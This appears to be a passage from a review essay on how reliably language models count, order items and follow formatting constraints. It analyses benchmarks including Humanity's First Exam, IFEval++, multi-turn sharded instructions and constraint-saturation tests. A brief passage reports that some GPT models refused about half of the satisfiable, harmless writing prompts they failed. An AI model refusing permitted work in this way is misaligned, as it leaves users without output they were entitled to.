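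The evidence therefore suggests that the models have trouble keeping track of position among identical items. It doesn't establish that they are generally unable to follow rules, or that other help could not improve their performance. Dai and Fan found no prompt that raised the capacity, but they tried little beyond switching reasoning on and adding neutral text. A model just past its capacity may also succeed fairly often, because the definition sets the boundary at a success rate of one half.

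A program could easily count the items if it received them intact. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the row into a tool, the copies were exact only up to 420 items for one model and 448 for the other. A model that pastes a longer row into its own code may therefore get an exact count of a faulty copy. Letting the program read the original text avoids this problem.

### One rule at every size

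In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) count a model as competent only if it answers correctly at every size of a problem and in every equivalent wording, a stricter standard than a good average score. A finite test can find violations of this standard but can't confirm that a model meets it.

The main test describes people in a line, using shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The model must say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The number of people ranges from 4 to 1,024, with 200 questions at each size. Each question also has a second version that rewords some statements in reverse ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffles the statements.

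GPT-4.1 answered both versions correctly 97 percent of the time with 4 people and 57 percent with 1,024. Its average accuracy fell less, from 98 to 73 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning showed a similar decline.

The bounds on serial computation do not explain these failures, because the task has a shortcut. The person at each end of the line appears in only one statement. If Amy appears only once, in a statement that puts her in front of someone, she is first in the line, and the model can ignore everyone else. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this and do not claim to have measured a limit on the number of reasoning steps. The model may fail because it has difficulty finding the right statement among a thousand or handling the reversed wording.

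Reasoning helped far more here than in counting. Across all sizes up to 1,024, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original wording rose from 77 percent without reasoning to 98 percent at low effort and 99.9 percent at high effort. With 2,048 people, accuracy at high effort was 94 percent on the original wording but only 65 percent on the reworded statements. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they reworded the statements at that size, so the drop may not be due to length alone. Qwen3.5-27B, with a budget of 24,000 reasoning tokens, got nearly all its finished answers right, but it left so many unfinished that its overall accuracy was 87 percent on the original wording and 79 percent on the reworded statements.

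Jiang and Zhai also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on other relations and tested it on "in front of" and "behind". Supervised training on correct answers raised its accuracy to 100 percent on the relations it had practised but barely changed its accuracy on the new relation. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, raised accuracy on the new relation from 56 to 81 percent with the original wording, about the level of the untrained 27-billion-parameter model. Only 28 of the 600 training steps provided any learning signal.

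Such a small correction suggests that much of the ability was already there. In lines of up to 32 people, the untrained model answered "yes" to 96 percent of the original questions, although the right answer was "no" for half of them. Yet a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations) could recover the right answer. For these short lines, the failure looks more like a strong bias towards one answer than a missing ability. Training did not fix the problem with long lines. In lines of 256 or more people, the trained model's answers to the two wordings agreed no more often than chance would predict.

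Success at every tested size can also be misleading. An earlier version of the test listed the names in the order the people stood. After training on such prompts, Qwen3.5-9B scored at least 99 percent at every size up to 2,048, in both wordings. When Jiang and Zhai shuffled the names, its accuracy fell to 62 percent on one wording and 66 percent on the other.

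## Asking the same question again, in the same words or in others

Some researchers test counting and ordering by making a task longer until the model fails. Others keep the task short and repeat it many times, in the same words or with small changes. The pattern of failures can show whether they come from particular questions, particular wordings or chance.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, Google DeepMind's test of elementary tasks, combines exact repetition with small variations. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a family as an original question (the seed) and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. One public prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order.

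The main measure is family pass^4. A model passes a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly in four runs, so all 16 answers must be right. According to Faisal, each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or code. Under the counting formula for pass^k, one wrong answer in six lowers a prompt's pass^4 from 1 to 5/15, or one third.

Kelly and colleagues report that the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly in a single run but averaged only 85.8 percent on family pass^4, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. All five reached 100 percent on family pass@4, a more lenient measure that Kelly and colleagues treat as the ceiling of a model's capability. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

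A ceiling of 100 percent suggests that the best models can do everything in the test but don't do it every time, though this depends on how the ceiling is defined. Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once, which could mean one right answer among the 16 or at least one right answer to each of the four prompts. The results of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, show why the difference matters.

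Astra answered 97.8 percent of prompts correctly in a single run and passed 92.4 percent of families. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, it would pass only 0.978^16, or 70 percent, of families. So its errors must cluster in a few of them. The wrong answers add up to 2.2 percent of 544 prompts, the equivalent of 12 prompts failed on every run, and they fall in roughly ten families. Two quite different models would produce these figures:

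- One never solves 12 particular prompts, spread over ten families, and always solves the rest.
- The other has ten families in which it gets every prompt right about 70 percent of the time, and makes no errors elsewhere.

The 12 unsolvable prompts would look like a capability limit, at least for a model that can only try again, while the ten shaky families would look like a control deficit. A family pass@4 of 100 percent rules out unsolvable prompts only if the measure requires a right answer to each prompt, rather than just one per family. The share of individual prompts that a model solves at least once is better evidence of whether such prompts exist than any family score.

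A low score on family pass^4 also doesn't necessarily mean that a model usually fails. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 percent of families, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6 percent. A model that answered each prompt correctly 90 percent of the time would pass about as many families as the weakest model did (0.9^16, or 18.5 percent). That is still a bad result for someone building an automated workflow.

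### Errors in reading pictures

Most of the remaining errors involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues class 73 percent of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) breaks these errors down by type. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounts for 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounting distinct objects accounts for 23 percent.

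This is partly because 58 percent of the test's prompts include a picture. Rojas counts 316 prompts with an image and 228 with text only. But if at least 73 percent of the errors were on prompts with pictures and at most 27 percent were on text prompts, the error rate was at least about twice as high on prompts with pictures. These figures pool all 18 models, and the weaker ones made most of the errors, so the best models may have a different mix of errors.

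Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish news report, makes the stronger claim that more computing time does not solve the problem. Extra reasoning probably helps less with images because written reasoning works on whatever the model has already taken from the picture. A model that has misjudged an object's position can reason for a long time about the wrong position. On text tasks, a model can check its work against the tokens of the question.

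This makes the visual errors look closer to a capability limit than the rest, but the evidence is mixed. If a model reads the neon sign correctly on some runs, the colours can't be missing from its internal representation, because a sequence of five colours is too long to guess by luck. A correct mug count is weaker evidence, because a model that is unsure between three, four and five will often guess the right number. An experimenter could give the same model an enlarged crop of the relevant part of the picture. If the errors disappeared, that would show that the model can interpret the objects and only has trouble seeing them at the original size.

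### Choosing the exam's questions

To build the test, Kelly and colleagues began with social media posts that showed language models making elementary mistakes. They wrote a pilot set of 500 prompts, sorted the skills involved into 23 kinds, and then wrote new seeds for each kind. Reviewers had to agree that a seed was simple, that ordinary people could solve it without expert knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

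Each seed also had to cause at least one error when five models answered it four times each. This filter removes most of the questions that models always solve, but it keeps many that they nearly always solve. If all five models solve a seed 97 percent of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers is 1 − 0.97^20, or 46 percent, so nearly half of such seeds would stay in. If they solve it 99 percent of the time, the chance is 18 percent.

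So the scores do not estimate how often a model fails on simple questions in general. The filter favors questions that models answer inconsistently, which widens the gap between one run and sixteen. It is not the sole cause of the gap, because a model perfectly reliable on these questions would still score 100 percent on both measures. The leading models are also newer than the five in the trial, so the seeds were not selected because these models happened to fail on them.

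Comparisons between companies are less reliable. The trial used two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. A weakness specific to Google's or Anthropic's models therefore had eight chances to contribute a seed to the test, compared with four for a weakness specific to OpenAI's. If new models inherit their predecessors' weaknesses, this favours OpenAI, whose models took the top two places. The size of this effect is hard to guess and may be small.

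A filter that looks for failures also tends to keep faulty questions, because a model will reliably "fail" a question with a wrong answer key. Human checks guard against this. Faisal reports that at least three of four independent raters answered each seed correctly, so a badly wrong key is unlikely. But the raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, below Astra's 97.8 percent. Their mistakes may have been careless, but the score makes it harder to claim that these tasks are trivial for people and not for the best models. A single-attempt score also does not establish the stronger claim that people would be more consistent over 16 answers.

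### Ten versions of one instruction

The variations in Humanity's First Exam change several things at once, so a failure may come from the new wording or from a harder picture. Instructions about the form of an answer allow a cleaner comparison, because a short program can check whether the model followed them. The established test IFEval has 541 prompts with 25 types of such instructions, such as a minimum number of words. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expands it into IFEval++ by adding nine related prompts, called "cousin prompts", to each original.

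Suppose the original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. Three of its cousins reword the request. Three add a harmless instruction that the scoring program does not check, such as leaving a blank line between paragraphs. The last three change the requirement or the task, for instance by asking for "around 450 words".

Reliable@10 is the share of the 541 cases in which a model satisfies all ten prompts, answering each once, whereas pass^10 would repeat a single prompt ten times. By default, Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token, so chance plays little part and a difference in results between two cousin prompts comes mainly from the prompts themselves.

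All 46 models tested did worse on the full sets of ten prompts than on the original prompts. GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop, 18.3 percent, satisfying 95.9 percent of the originals and 78.4 percent of the full sets. The following table compares some of the results with the accuracy expected if failures were independent, which is the accuracy on the originals raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Original prompt | All ten, if failures were independent | All ten, observed |
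|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 66% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 44% | 71.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3% | 18% | 61.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 0.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 0.4% | 22.2% |

Every model did much better than it would have if its failures were independent, so failures cluster in certain cases. If they clustered completely, with each model failing all ten prompts of a case or none, the last column would equal the first. GPT-5 lies between these extremes. Some of its failures come from the case as a whole, perhaps because the requirement is hard or the prompt is faulty. Others depend on which of the ten versions it received.

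GPT-5 failed the original prompt in about 22 of the 541 cases and at least one of the ten prompts in about 117. In about 95 cases, then, it satisfied the original but failed at least one closely related prompt, so a user who tried only the original would have thought the model dependable.

These 95 cases are good candidates for a control deficit, but a cousin prompt can also be harder than the original. Writing around 450 words takes more precision than writing at least 400, which a model can safely meet by writing 600. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem in a small pilot experiment with 48 prompts that set a word limit. They changed only the number, in steps of ten from 50 to 800. Qwen3-8B failed many prompts after a change as small as "at most 600" to "at most 610". Any answer that meets the lower limit also meets the higher one, so the new prompt is no harder to satisfy, and the model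 could have repeated its earlier answer.

Greedy decoding probably exaggerates such switches, because a small shift in probabilities can turn consistent success into consistent failure. Anyone who uses greedy decoding still encounters the failure.

#### Which changes do the most damage

Rewording lowered success rates the least. GPT-5 satisfied the original and all three reworded versions in 90.4 percent of cases, compared with 88.7 percent when the three variants changed a requirement or the task and 86.5 percent when they added a harmless instruction. The difference was larger for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which fell from 92.1 percent on the originals to 88.9 percent with the rewordings and to 80.0 percent with the extra instructions.

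Extra instructions lowered scores even though the scoring program checks only the original requirement. The model had to do the same thing as before, with one more thing to attend to. A stronger version of this effect occurs when a prompt contains many constraints. Rewording lowered scores only slightly, which suggests that models mostly understand the request however the user phrases it, and have more trouble carrying it out.

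Larger models generally did better, but size alone predicted scores poorly. Qwen3-14B scored below Qwen3-32B on the original prompts but above it on all ten. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 71.0 percent on the full sets, compared with 57.1 percent for its predecessor of the same size, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Gemma-3-27B rose from 17th among the open models on the originals to 7th on the full sets. If raw capacity were the main obstacle, two models with the same number of weights should not be 14 points apart. The difference must come largely from training, which can add new abilities as well as make existing ones more reliable.

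#### What more attempts recover

Dong and colleagues also drew several answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1 and used a program to pick one that met the requirements. With three answers per prompt, the small models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B beat the 71.0 percent that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct achieved with one. Scores rose up to about 12 answers and then levelled off.

Many of the small models' failures are therefore control deficits, if inference-time control can include a dozen attempts and a format checker. Even with 12 answers per prompt, the models almost never satisfied some prompts, which may be beyond their capability or faulty.

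The experiment counts a prompt as solved if any of the answers passes, which assumes a perfect checker. This is fair for most format rules, since a word counter, for example, needs only the user's instruction. Someone still has to turn the instruction into the right check, and Dong and colleagues suggest using a language model for that. They also warn that other tasks may have no suitable checker.

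More reasoning before the answer usually helped too, especially for GPT-5-mini, although it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. Asking a model beforehand how confident it was of following the instruction barely helped predict whether it would. In two small models, stated confidence scored 0.55 and 0.52 as a predictor, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe applied before the model began to write scored 0.76 in both. So the outcome was already partly predictable before the answer began, but the models' stated confidence reflected little of this.

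Dong and colleagues also improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training it on more variants of the IFEval prompts. The share of sets in which it answered every prompt correctly rose steadily to above 45 percent, while training on a general collection of instructions slightly lowered that share. They had removed only exact duplicates of the test prompts from the training data, so the model practised on close variants of them. The gain is evidence that the skill can be trained, but only weak evidence that it would carry over to unfamiliar requirements.

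### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that much of models' measured sensitivity to how prompts are worded came from rigid scoring, which rejects a right answer when a new prompt leads the model to give it in a different form. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, the scores varied much less from one prompt to the next.

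This explanation cannot account for most of the IFEval++ results. A program that counts words gives the same count whatever synonyms the model chooses, and a 380-word answer is too short for a 400-word minimum however it is phrased. Rigid scoring could still cause some of the losses on changed requirements. "Around 450 words" does not specify how far from 450 an answer may be, but the program must apply a fixed cutoff.

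Faulty prompts are the other possible artefact, since Dong and colleagues used a language model to write the cousins. A second model checked each prompt against the scoring code. In a trial with 3,000 deliberately spoiled prompts, it caught all but three. Those prompts were spoiled by a model told to insert errors, and accidental errors may be subtler. But GPT-5 satisfied all ten prompts in 78.4 percent of cases, so at least that share contains no impossible prompt. Bad prompts could explain some of the remaining fifth, but not why small models, given a few more attempts, satisfied prompts they had failed before.

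The two findings can be reconciled. When only the wording changes and the scoring is sound, strong models lose a few points across several versions of a prompt, which fits the view that earlier work overstated the problem. Larger losses appear when the content of the request changes slightly, and better scoring does not remove them.

### One task spread over several messages

People often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects a model by splitting complete instructions into pieces they call shards. One of their examples is a school problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long until the boy is ready, then adds one fact in each later message.

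A model that answers too early can make its later answers worse. If the user has said that someone makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but hasn't yet said that some melt, the model may answer that this takes three hours. With the melting included, the right answer is five. When the user then mentions the melting, the wrong answer is already part of the text the model reads.

Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models on 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, ten times in each condition. Performance fell by an average of 39 percent when the instruction arrived in pieces. To check that splitting the instructions hadn't garbled them, they also gave the models all the pieces at once as a list. Performance was then 95.1 percent of its level with the original wording. The three smallest or weakest models lost more, between 8 and 14 percent.

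This control is also further evidence on rewording. Laban and Hayashi scored most of the tasks by running the code or checking the numerical answer, so the reply's wording mattered little. With this scoring, a fairly thorough rewriting of the instruction lowered most models' scores by only a few percent, while the order in which they received the information lowered them far more.

#### Aptitude and unreliability

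Laban and Hayashi divide the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores from ten runs of the same instruction, roughly how well the model does in its better runs. Unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the split conversations, aptitude fell by an average of 16 percent while unreliability rose by 112 percent. For the same instruction, the good runs scored about 50 points higher than the bad ones.

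Part of this contrast comes from how aptitude and unreliability are defined. On four of the six tasks, a run scores either 0 or 100. With ten such runs and the usual percentile calculation, aptitude is 100 if at least two runs succeed. If the success rate on an instruction falls from 90 to 40 percent, expected aptitude falls only from 100 to 96, while expected unreliability rises from 30 to 96. A large loss of average performance will therefore appear mostly as unreliability unless the model fails nearly every time.

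Total failure on an instruction remained fairly uncommon. For most instructions that a model could handle in one message, it still succeeded in a fair share of the split conversations. A control deficit should produce this pattern, which is hard to explain as a missing ability.

Lowering the temperature reduced inconsistency much more when the model got the whole instruction at once than when the instruction was split across a conversation. With the whole instruction, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points as the temperature went from 1 to 0. In the split conversations, with the simulated user still at a temperature of 1, it fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's did not fall at all. With both the model and the simulated user at 0, unreliability of about 30 points remained. Laban and Hayashi note that current systems are not perfectly repeatable even at 0. A tiny difference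 in an early reply can lead the user to reveal a different fact next, and the conversations then diverge.

The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions about things the user hadn't yet said. The models also relied too much on their own earlier attempts and gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause deterioration.

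GPT-4o-mini played the user in the simulation, and another part of the software decided whether a reply contained an answer, so either could make mistakes. Laban and Hayashi inspected several hundred conversations by hand and found such mistakes in fewer than 5 percent, and ones that put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2 percent. The design also helps the models in split conversations, where they can make several attempts and succeed if any is right, whereas they get only one attempt when the instruction is complete. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the size of the effect may be quite different in current ones.

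In one condition, the user ended the split conversation by restating every piece of the instruction in a single message. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o from 59.1 to 76.6 percent, while the same list of pieces in a new conversation gave 90.9 percent. In both cases the model had all the information in one message, and the main difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong attempts. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern, with 50.4 percent in the split conversation, 66.5 percent after the restatement and 84.4 percent in a new conversation. For these two models, software that gathered the user's facts and sent them in a new conversation would remove most of the loss without changing the weights.

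## Adding constraints to a single request

In Dong and colleagues' IFEval++ tests, adding one harmless instruction lowered models' scores. Real requests often combine several instructions, such as a word limit, a list of required terms and a ban on bullet points. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured how well 15 models follow instructions as the number of constraints in one request grows from 1 to 12.

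The Constraint Saturation Evaluation benchmark has 36 types of constraint, all of which a program can check. A prompt with four constraints might ask for a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Another program discards combinations whose constraints contradict each other. With eight constraints, it discards about 82 percent of random draws. Each model answered about 4,500 prompts once, at a temperature of zero.

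### Eight constraints at once

Vasileva fitted a formula to the average share of individual constraints that the models satisfied when a prompt contained k of them:

r(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

When a prompt had one constraint, the models satisfied it about 72 percent of the time. Each added constraint multiplied the share of constraints satisfied by 0.922. For prompts with eight constraints, this formula gives 72.0 × 0.922^7, or about 41 percent. The models satisfied all eight constraints on 5.7 percent of those prompts. The formula was fitted on prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

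If a model had a 41 percent chance of satisfying each constraint and failures were independent, it would satisfy all eight with probability 0.41^8, which is under 0.1 percent. The observed rate of satisfying all eight is low, but about 70 times higher than that.

Part of the reason is that 41 percent is an average over very different models. The table shows five of them. The fourth column is each model's rate raised to the eighth power, and the last is the smallest number of constraints at which the model fully satisfied fewer than half of its prompts.

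| Model | Rate with one constraint | Rate per constraint with eight | All eight, if failures were independent | Full success falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 17.1% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 66.3% | 3.7% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 53.8% | 0.7% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 0.1% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | under 0.1% | 3 |

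The average of these eighth powers over all 15 models is 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of it. So differences among models explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it.

The constraints differ just as much. With eight or more in the prompt, the models avoided a forbidden word 87 percent of the time but hit an exact character count only 4.5 percent of the time. Such differences raise the rate of full success only if easy constraints tend to appear together in the same prompts. If half of all constraints always succeeded and half always failed, a quarter of random pairs would succeed in full, the same as if every constraint had a 50 percent chance. The filter for contradictions makes the combinations less random, so it may well group easy constraints together. But when Vasileva multiplied the success rates of the particular constraints in each prompt, the prediction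 for eight was still about four points too low.

The rest comes from failures that occur together. A response with the wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint that depends on that number, and a refusal breaks nearly every constraint. Vasileva found an average correlation of only 0.067 between the failures of two constraints and calls them nearly independent. That is fair for a pair, but small correlations add up over eight constraints. If each constraint is met 41 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.067 raises the chance of meeting all eight from 0.08 percent to 0.5 percent under a beta-binomial model, a standard model of clustered successes.

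Vasileva concludes that the collapse comes from accumulation, in which the probabilities of satisfying each constraint multiply, and not from interference between constraints. The correlations do suggest that few pairs of constraints conflict. But accumulation alone would leave the success rate for each constraint unchanged. At its single-constraint rate of 98.4 percent, GPT-5.5 would satisfy all eight independent constraints 88 percent of the time. Its rate per constraint instead fell to 80.2 percent, so each constraint was harder to satisfy alongside others than alone.

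### Near misses

The checking programs give partial credit as well as a pass or fail. A 48-word response to a prompt that requires 50 words fails but scores about 0.96. Vasileva defines the comprehension-maintenance gap as the average partial score minus the pass rate, and takes a wide gap as a sign that the model understood the constraint but did not keep to it through the whole response. The gap was 2 points for including required words and 50 points for never using the same word twice.

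Each added constraint lowered the success rate for structural constraints, such as exact numbers of words, sentences or paragraphs, by about 7.3 percent of its single-constraint level. For constraints on particular words and letters, the drop was 3.6 percent. Requirements to include certain words were among the less affected, and the success rate for a ban on one word fell by only about 1 percent.

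The likely reason is that a model can include the word "carbon" at any point, and nothing it writes later can undo this, while a word count depends on every word in the response. Adding "carbon" to a finished 50-word paragraph makes it 51 words, so meeting one constraint can break another. The model also cannot go back to trim an earlier sentence unless it drafts the text in its reasoning first.

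Vasileva goes further and suggests that constraints of this kind draw on a finite resource, but the evidence for that is thin. Across the 36 constraints, the correlation between the gap and the rate of decline was 0.58 in absolute value, barely stronger than the 0.57 for the constraint's initial difficulty. Partial credit is also a doubtful sign of comprehension in some cases. A writer unaware of a ban on the letter "j" would still use mostly other letters and score close to 1. The gap for forbidden letters was 49 points, yet success on them hardly fell as other constraints were added.

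The reading is more convincing for counts, since a model that had ignored a request for 50 words would seldom write 48. These near misses look like a lack of inference-time control, because a simple program could count the words and report that two are missing.

### Planning, correction and retries

Vasileva tested three ways of improving performance at inference time, each on three models. The first, telling the model to plan its response before writing, made no consistent difference compared with runs that had the same token allowance but no such instruction. With each added constraint, the success rate per constraint fell to 95.2 percent of its previous level with the instruction and 94.8 percent without it. Two of the three models wrote the plan every time, so failure to follow the instruction does not explain the result. Models that already reason before answering may have had little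 to gain from being told to plan.

In the second experiment, the model had to check and revise its own response. The rate of full success did not change for Claude Opus 4.7, rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5's threshold, the number of constraints at which it fully satisfied fewer than half of its prompts, moved from seven to eight. The model had to find its own mistakes without a program to count for it, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of exact feedback.

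The third was to draw five responses and count the prompt as solved if any of them passed. If the tries were independent and every prompt had the same chance of success, the largest gain for each of the three models tested would have been 51 to 54 points, but it was only 22 to 24. The five responses were nearly always different texts, so the model was failing repeatedly with different wording.

This suggests that the chance of success varies greatly from prompt to prompt. Suppose a model solves a third of prompts on average. If its chance of success were one third on every prompt, five tries would solve 87 percent, a gain of 53 points. If the chance were instead 0.6 on five ninths of the prompts and zero on the others, the average would be the same, but five tries would solve only 55 percent. That gain of 22 points is close to what Vasileva observed. Real prompts surely don't divide so neatly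 into two groups, and a model that fails a prompt five times may still have a small chance of solving it.

More retries of the same kind would therefore fix some failures but not others. A capability limit is most plausible for the failures that remain, although a faulty check or a consistent refusal would produce the same pattern.

The largest improvement came accidentally, from raising the token limit. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens, including their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three constraints to five when it was given the higher limit in the planning experiment's control, which included no plan. Claude Opus 4.7 went from tenth place to second when its limit rose from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. For these two models, the lower limit caused much of the apparent collapse. More constraints probably require more reasoning, so a fixed limit would also make performance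 fall faster as constraints are added.

### Failures that the test produced

The instructions told models to put the final answer between special tags so that the scorer could ignore everything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 47 percent of responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73 percent. Where the tags were missing, the scorer evaluated the whole text, including the reasoning. A model that wrote "I must avoid the letter k" in its reasoning would therefore be marked as breaking that rule, even if its final answer contained no k. Omitting the tags is also a failure to follow instructions, but the scorer would have recorded it as a failure to avoid the letter.

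Refusals have a similar effect, because they don't show whether the model could have written the text. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed, whereas the Llama models refused under 1 percent of theirs. On prompts that banned a letter, 443 of GPT-5.2's 493 failures were refusals, and the explanations contained the banned letter.

The checking programs also made mistakes. One could misread solutions to logic puzzles when a response contained more than one block of data, and correcting it would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's success on those puzzles from 15 to 59 percent. Vasileva fixed this and two other faults before the final analysis but left a fault in the program that reads ordered lists. The checks could also be too lenient. In 82 percent of the responses that passed the constraint on code blocks, the blocks were empty.

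These artefacts do not account for the main pattern, which is that performance falls as constraints are added. The Llama models always used the tags and almost never refused, but Llama 3.1 405B still fell from 62 percent with one constraint to 43 percent per constraint with eight. The artefacts matter most for comparisons between models and for any claim that a particular model has a limit at three or four constraints.

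### Fewer constraints in a longer conversation

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, tested fewer constraints in a setting closer to ordinary use. A simulated user develops a task over 4 to 10 messages and states one to three constraints along the way. The model writes only the last reply, which must meet all of them. Programs check the constraints in 1,245 of these tasks.

The average success rate of 14 models fell from 33.4 percent with one constraint to 20.5 percent with two and 12.5 percent with three. But the success rate per constraint did not fall, staying between 33 and 40 percent. The overall decline here comes from multiplying the per-constraint rates, unlike in Vasileva's results.

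The difference may be partly due to how Xu and colleagues selected the tasks. They kept a task only if a strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, met all its constraints in at least one of up to eight tries. Tasks with three constraints are less likely to pass this filter than tasks with one, so the three-constraint tasks that remained probably contain easier constraints. That would hide a decline in how often models meet each constraint.

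The models satisfied constraints from the first message as often as those from the last, and longer conversations made no detectable difference within this range, so forgetting does not seem to be the problem. In one example, the user asked for a poem in which the last word of each sentence becomes the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 linked two of three pairs correctly, but then followed a sentence ending in "sea" with one beginning "Sea-light".

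All 14 models, given one try each, failed 421 of the 1,168 tasks that nearly all of them had answered. Yet a strong model had solved almost all of those tasks when Xu and colleagues built the benchmark. A single failure by each model tested is therefore poor evidence that a task is beyond current models.

#### A story from A to Z

The hardest constraint in the benchmark asks for a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the models failed all 369 of their attempts. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 2 of 31 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 31, which shows that a correct answer can pass the check.

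The twelve models' failures look like a capability limit, but the evidence for any one model is weaker than the total suggests because each had only about 31 attempts. A model as good as Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a success rate of 2 in 31, would fail all 31 attempts about 13 percent of the time. All twelve are very unlikely to be that good, but one or two might be. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the twelve, was also one of the two models whose successes decided which tasks entered the benchmark.

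The open models also answered with reasoning switched off or limited. More importantly, the task can be split into easy parts. A current model can write a sentence that begins with a given letter, and a short program could request 26 such sentences one at a time, including the story so far in each request. Xu and colleagues did not test this. If it worked, the failure would be a control deficit for a system allowed to divide up the task, but a capability limit, or close to one, for a model that has to write the whole story in a single response.

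### Reasoning about a rule and then breaking it

A model can state a rule correctly in its reasoning and still break it in the answer. Vasileva describes a prompt that asked for seven sentences whose word counts form a palindrome, so that the first matches the seventh, the second matches the sixth, and so on. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted sentences, counted their words, found errors and revised, but its final sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two of the three pairs were off by one. Llama 3.1 405B passed without any visible reasoning by writing three sentences, adding a fourth, and then repeating the first three in reverse order.

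The Claude response is good evidence that the model understood the request. It lacked a reliable count of the final text, which any word processor provides.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested five Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on the 541 prompts of IFEval with reasoning switched on and off. The weights and the request stayed the same. Reasoning lowered overall scores by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but between 10 and 20 percent of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse.

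Reasoning tended to help with constraints that involve the whole response, such as a total word count or the frequency of a letter. It tended to hurt with constraints that a single slip can break, such as "use no commas" or "end with this exact phrase". Senthil Kumar drew up these two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so they would be expected to fit those results. However, reasoning then helped and hurt the same groups in all four Hunyuan models, a separate family.

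Much of the drop in scores with reasoning comes from longer answers, which have more chances to include a forbidden comma. Pooled over the Qwen3 models, reasoning lowered scores on the exact-form constraints by 8.5 points, but by only 1.8 points among pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than 20 percent.

The model could satisfy every prompt that switched in at least one mode with its existing weights. Qwen3-14B passed 76.5 percent of prompts without reasoning and another 4.8 percent only with it. Using a checker to pick the better of the two answers would therefore raise the pass rate to 81.3 percent, higher than either mode alone.

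Senthil Kumar also measured how relevant the reasoning was to each constraint, using a model trained to match search queries with passages. For constraints on the whole response, relevance had almost no correlation with success (0.02). It was highest in the 39 cases where the model passed without reasoning and failed with it. Senthil Kumar calls this an execution gap, meaning that the reasoning addresses the rule but the response does not follow it. The measure is rough, because a passage can be relevant to a word limit and still contain a wrong count. Still, the result makes it unlikely that most of these failures came from overlooking the rule.

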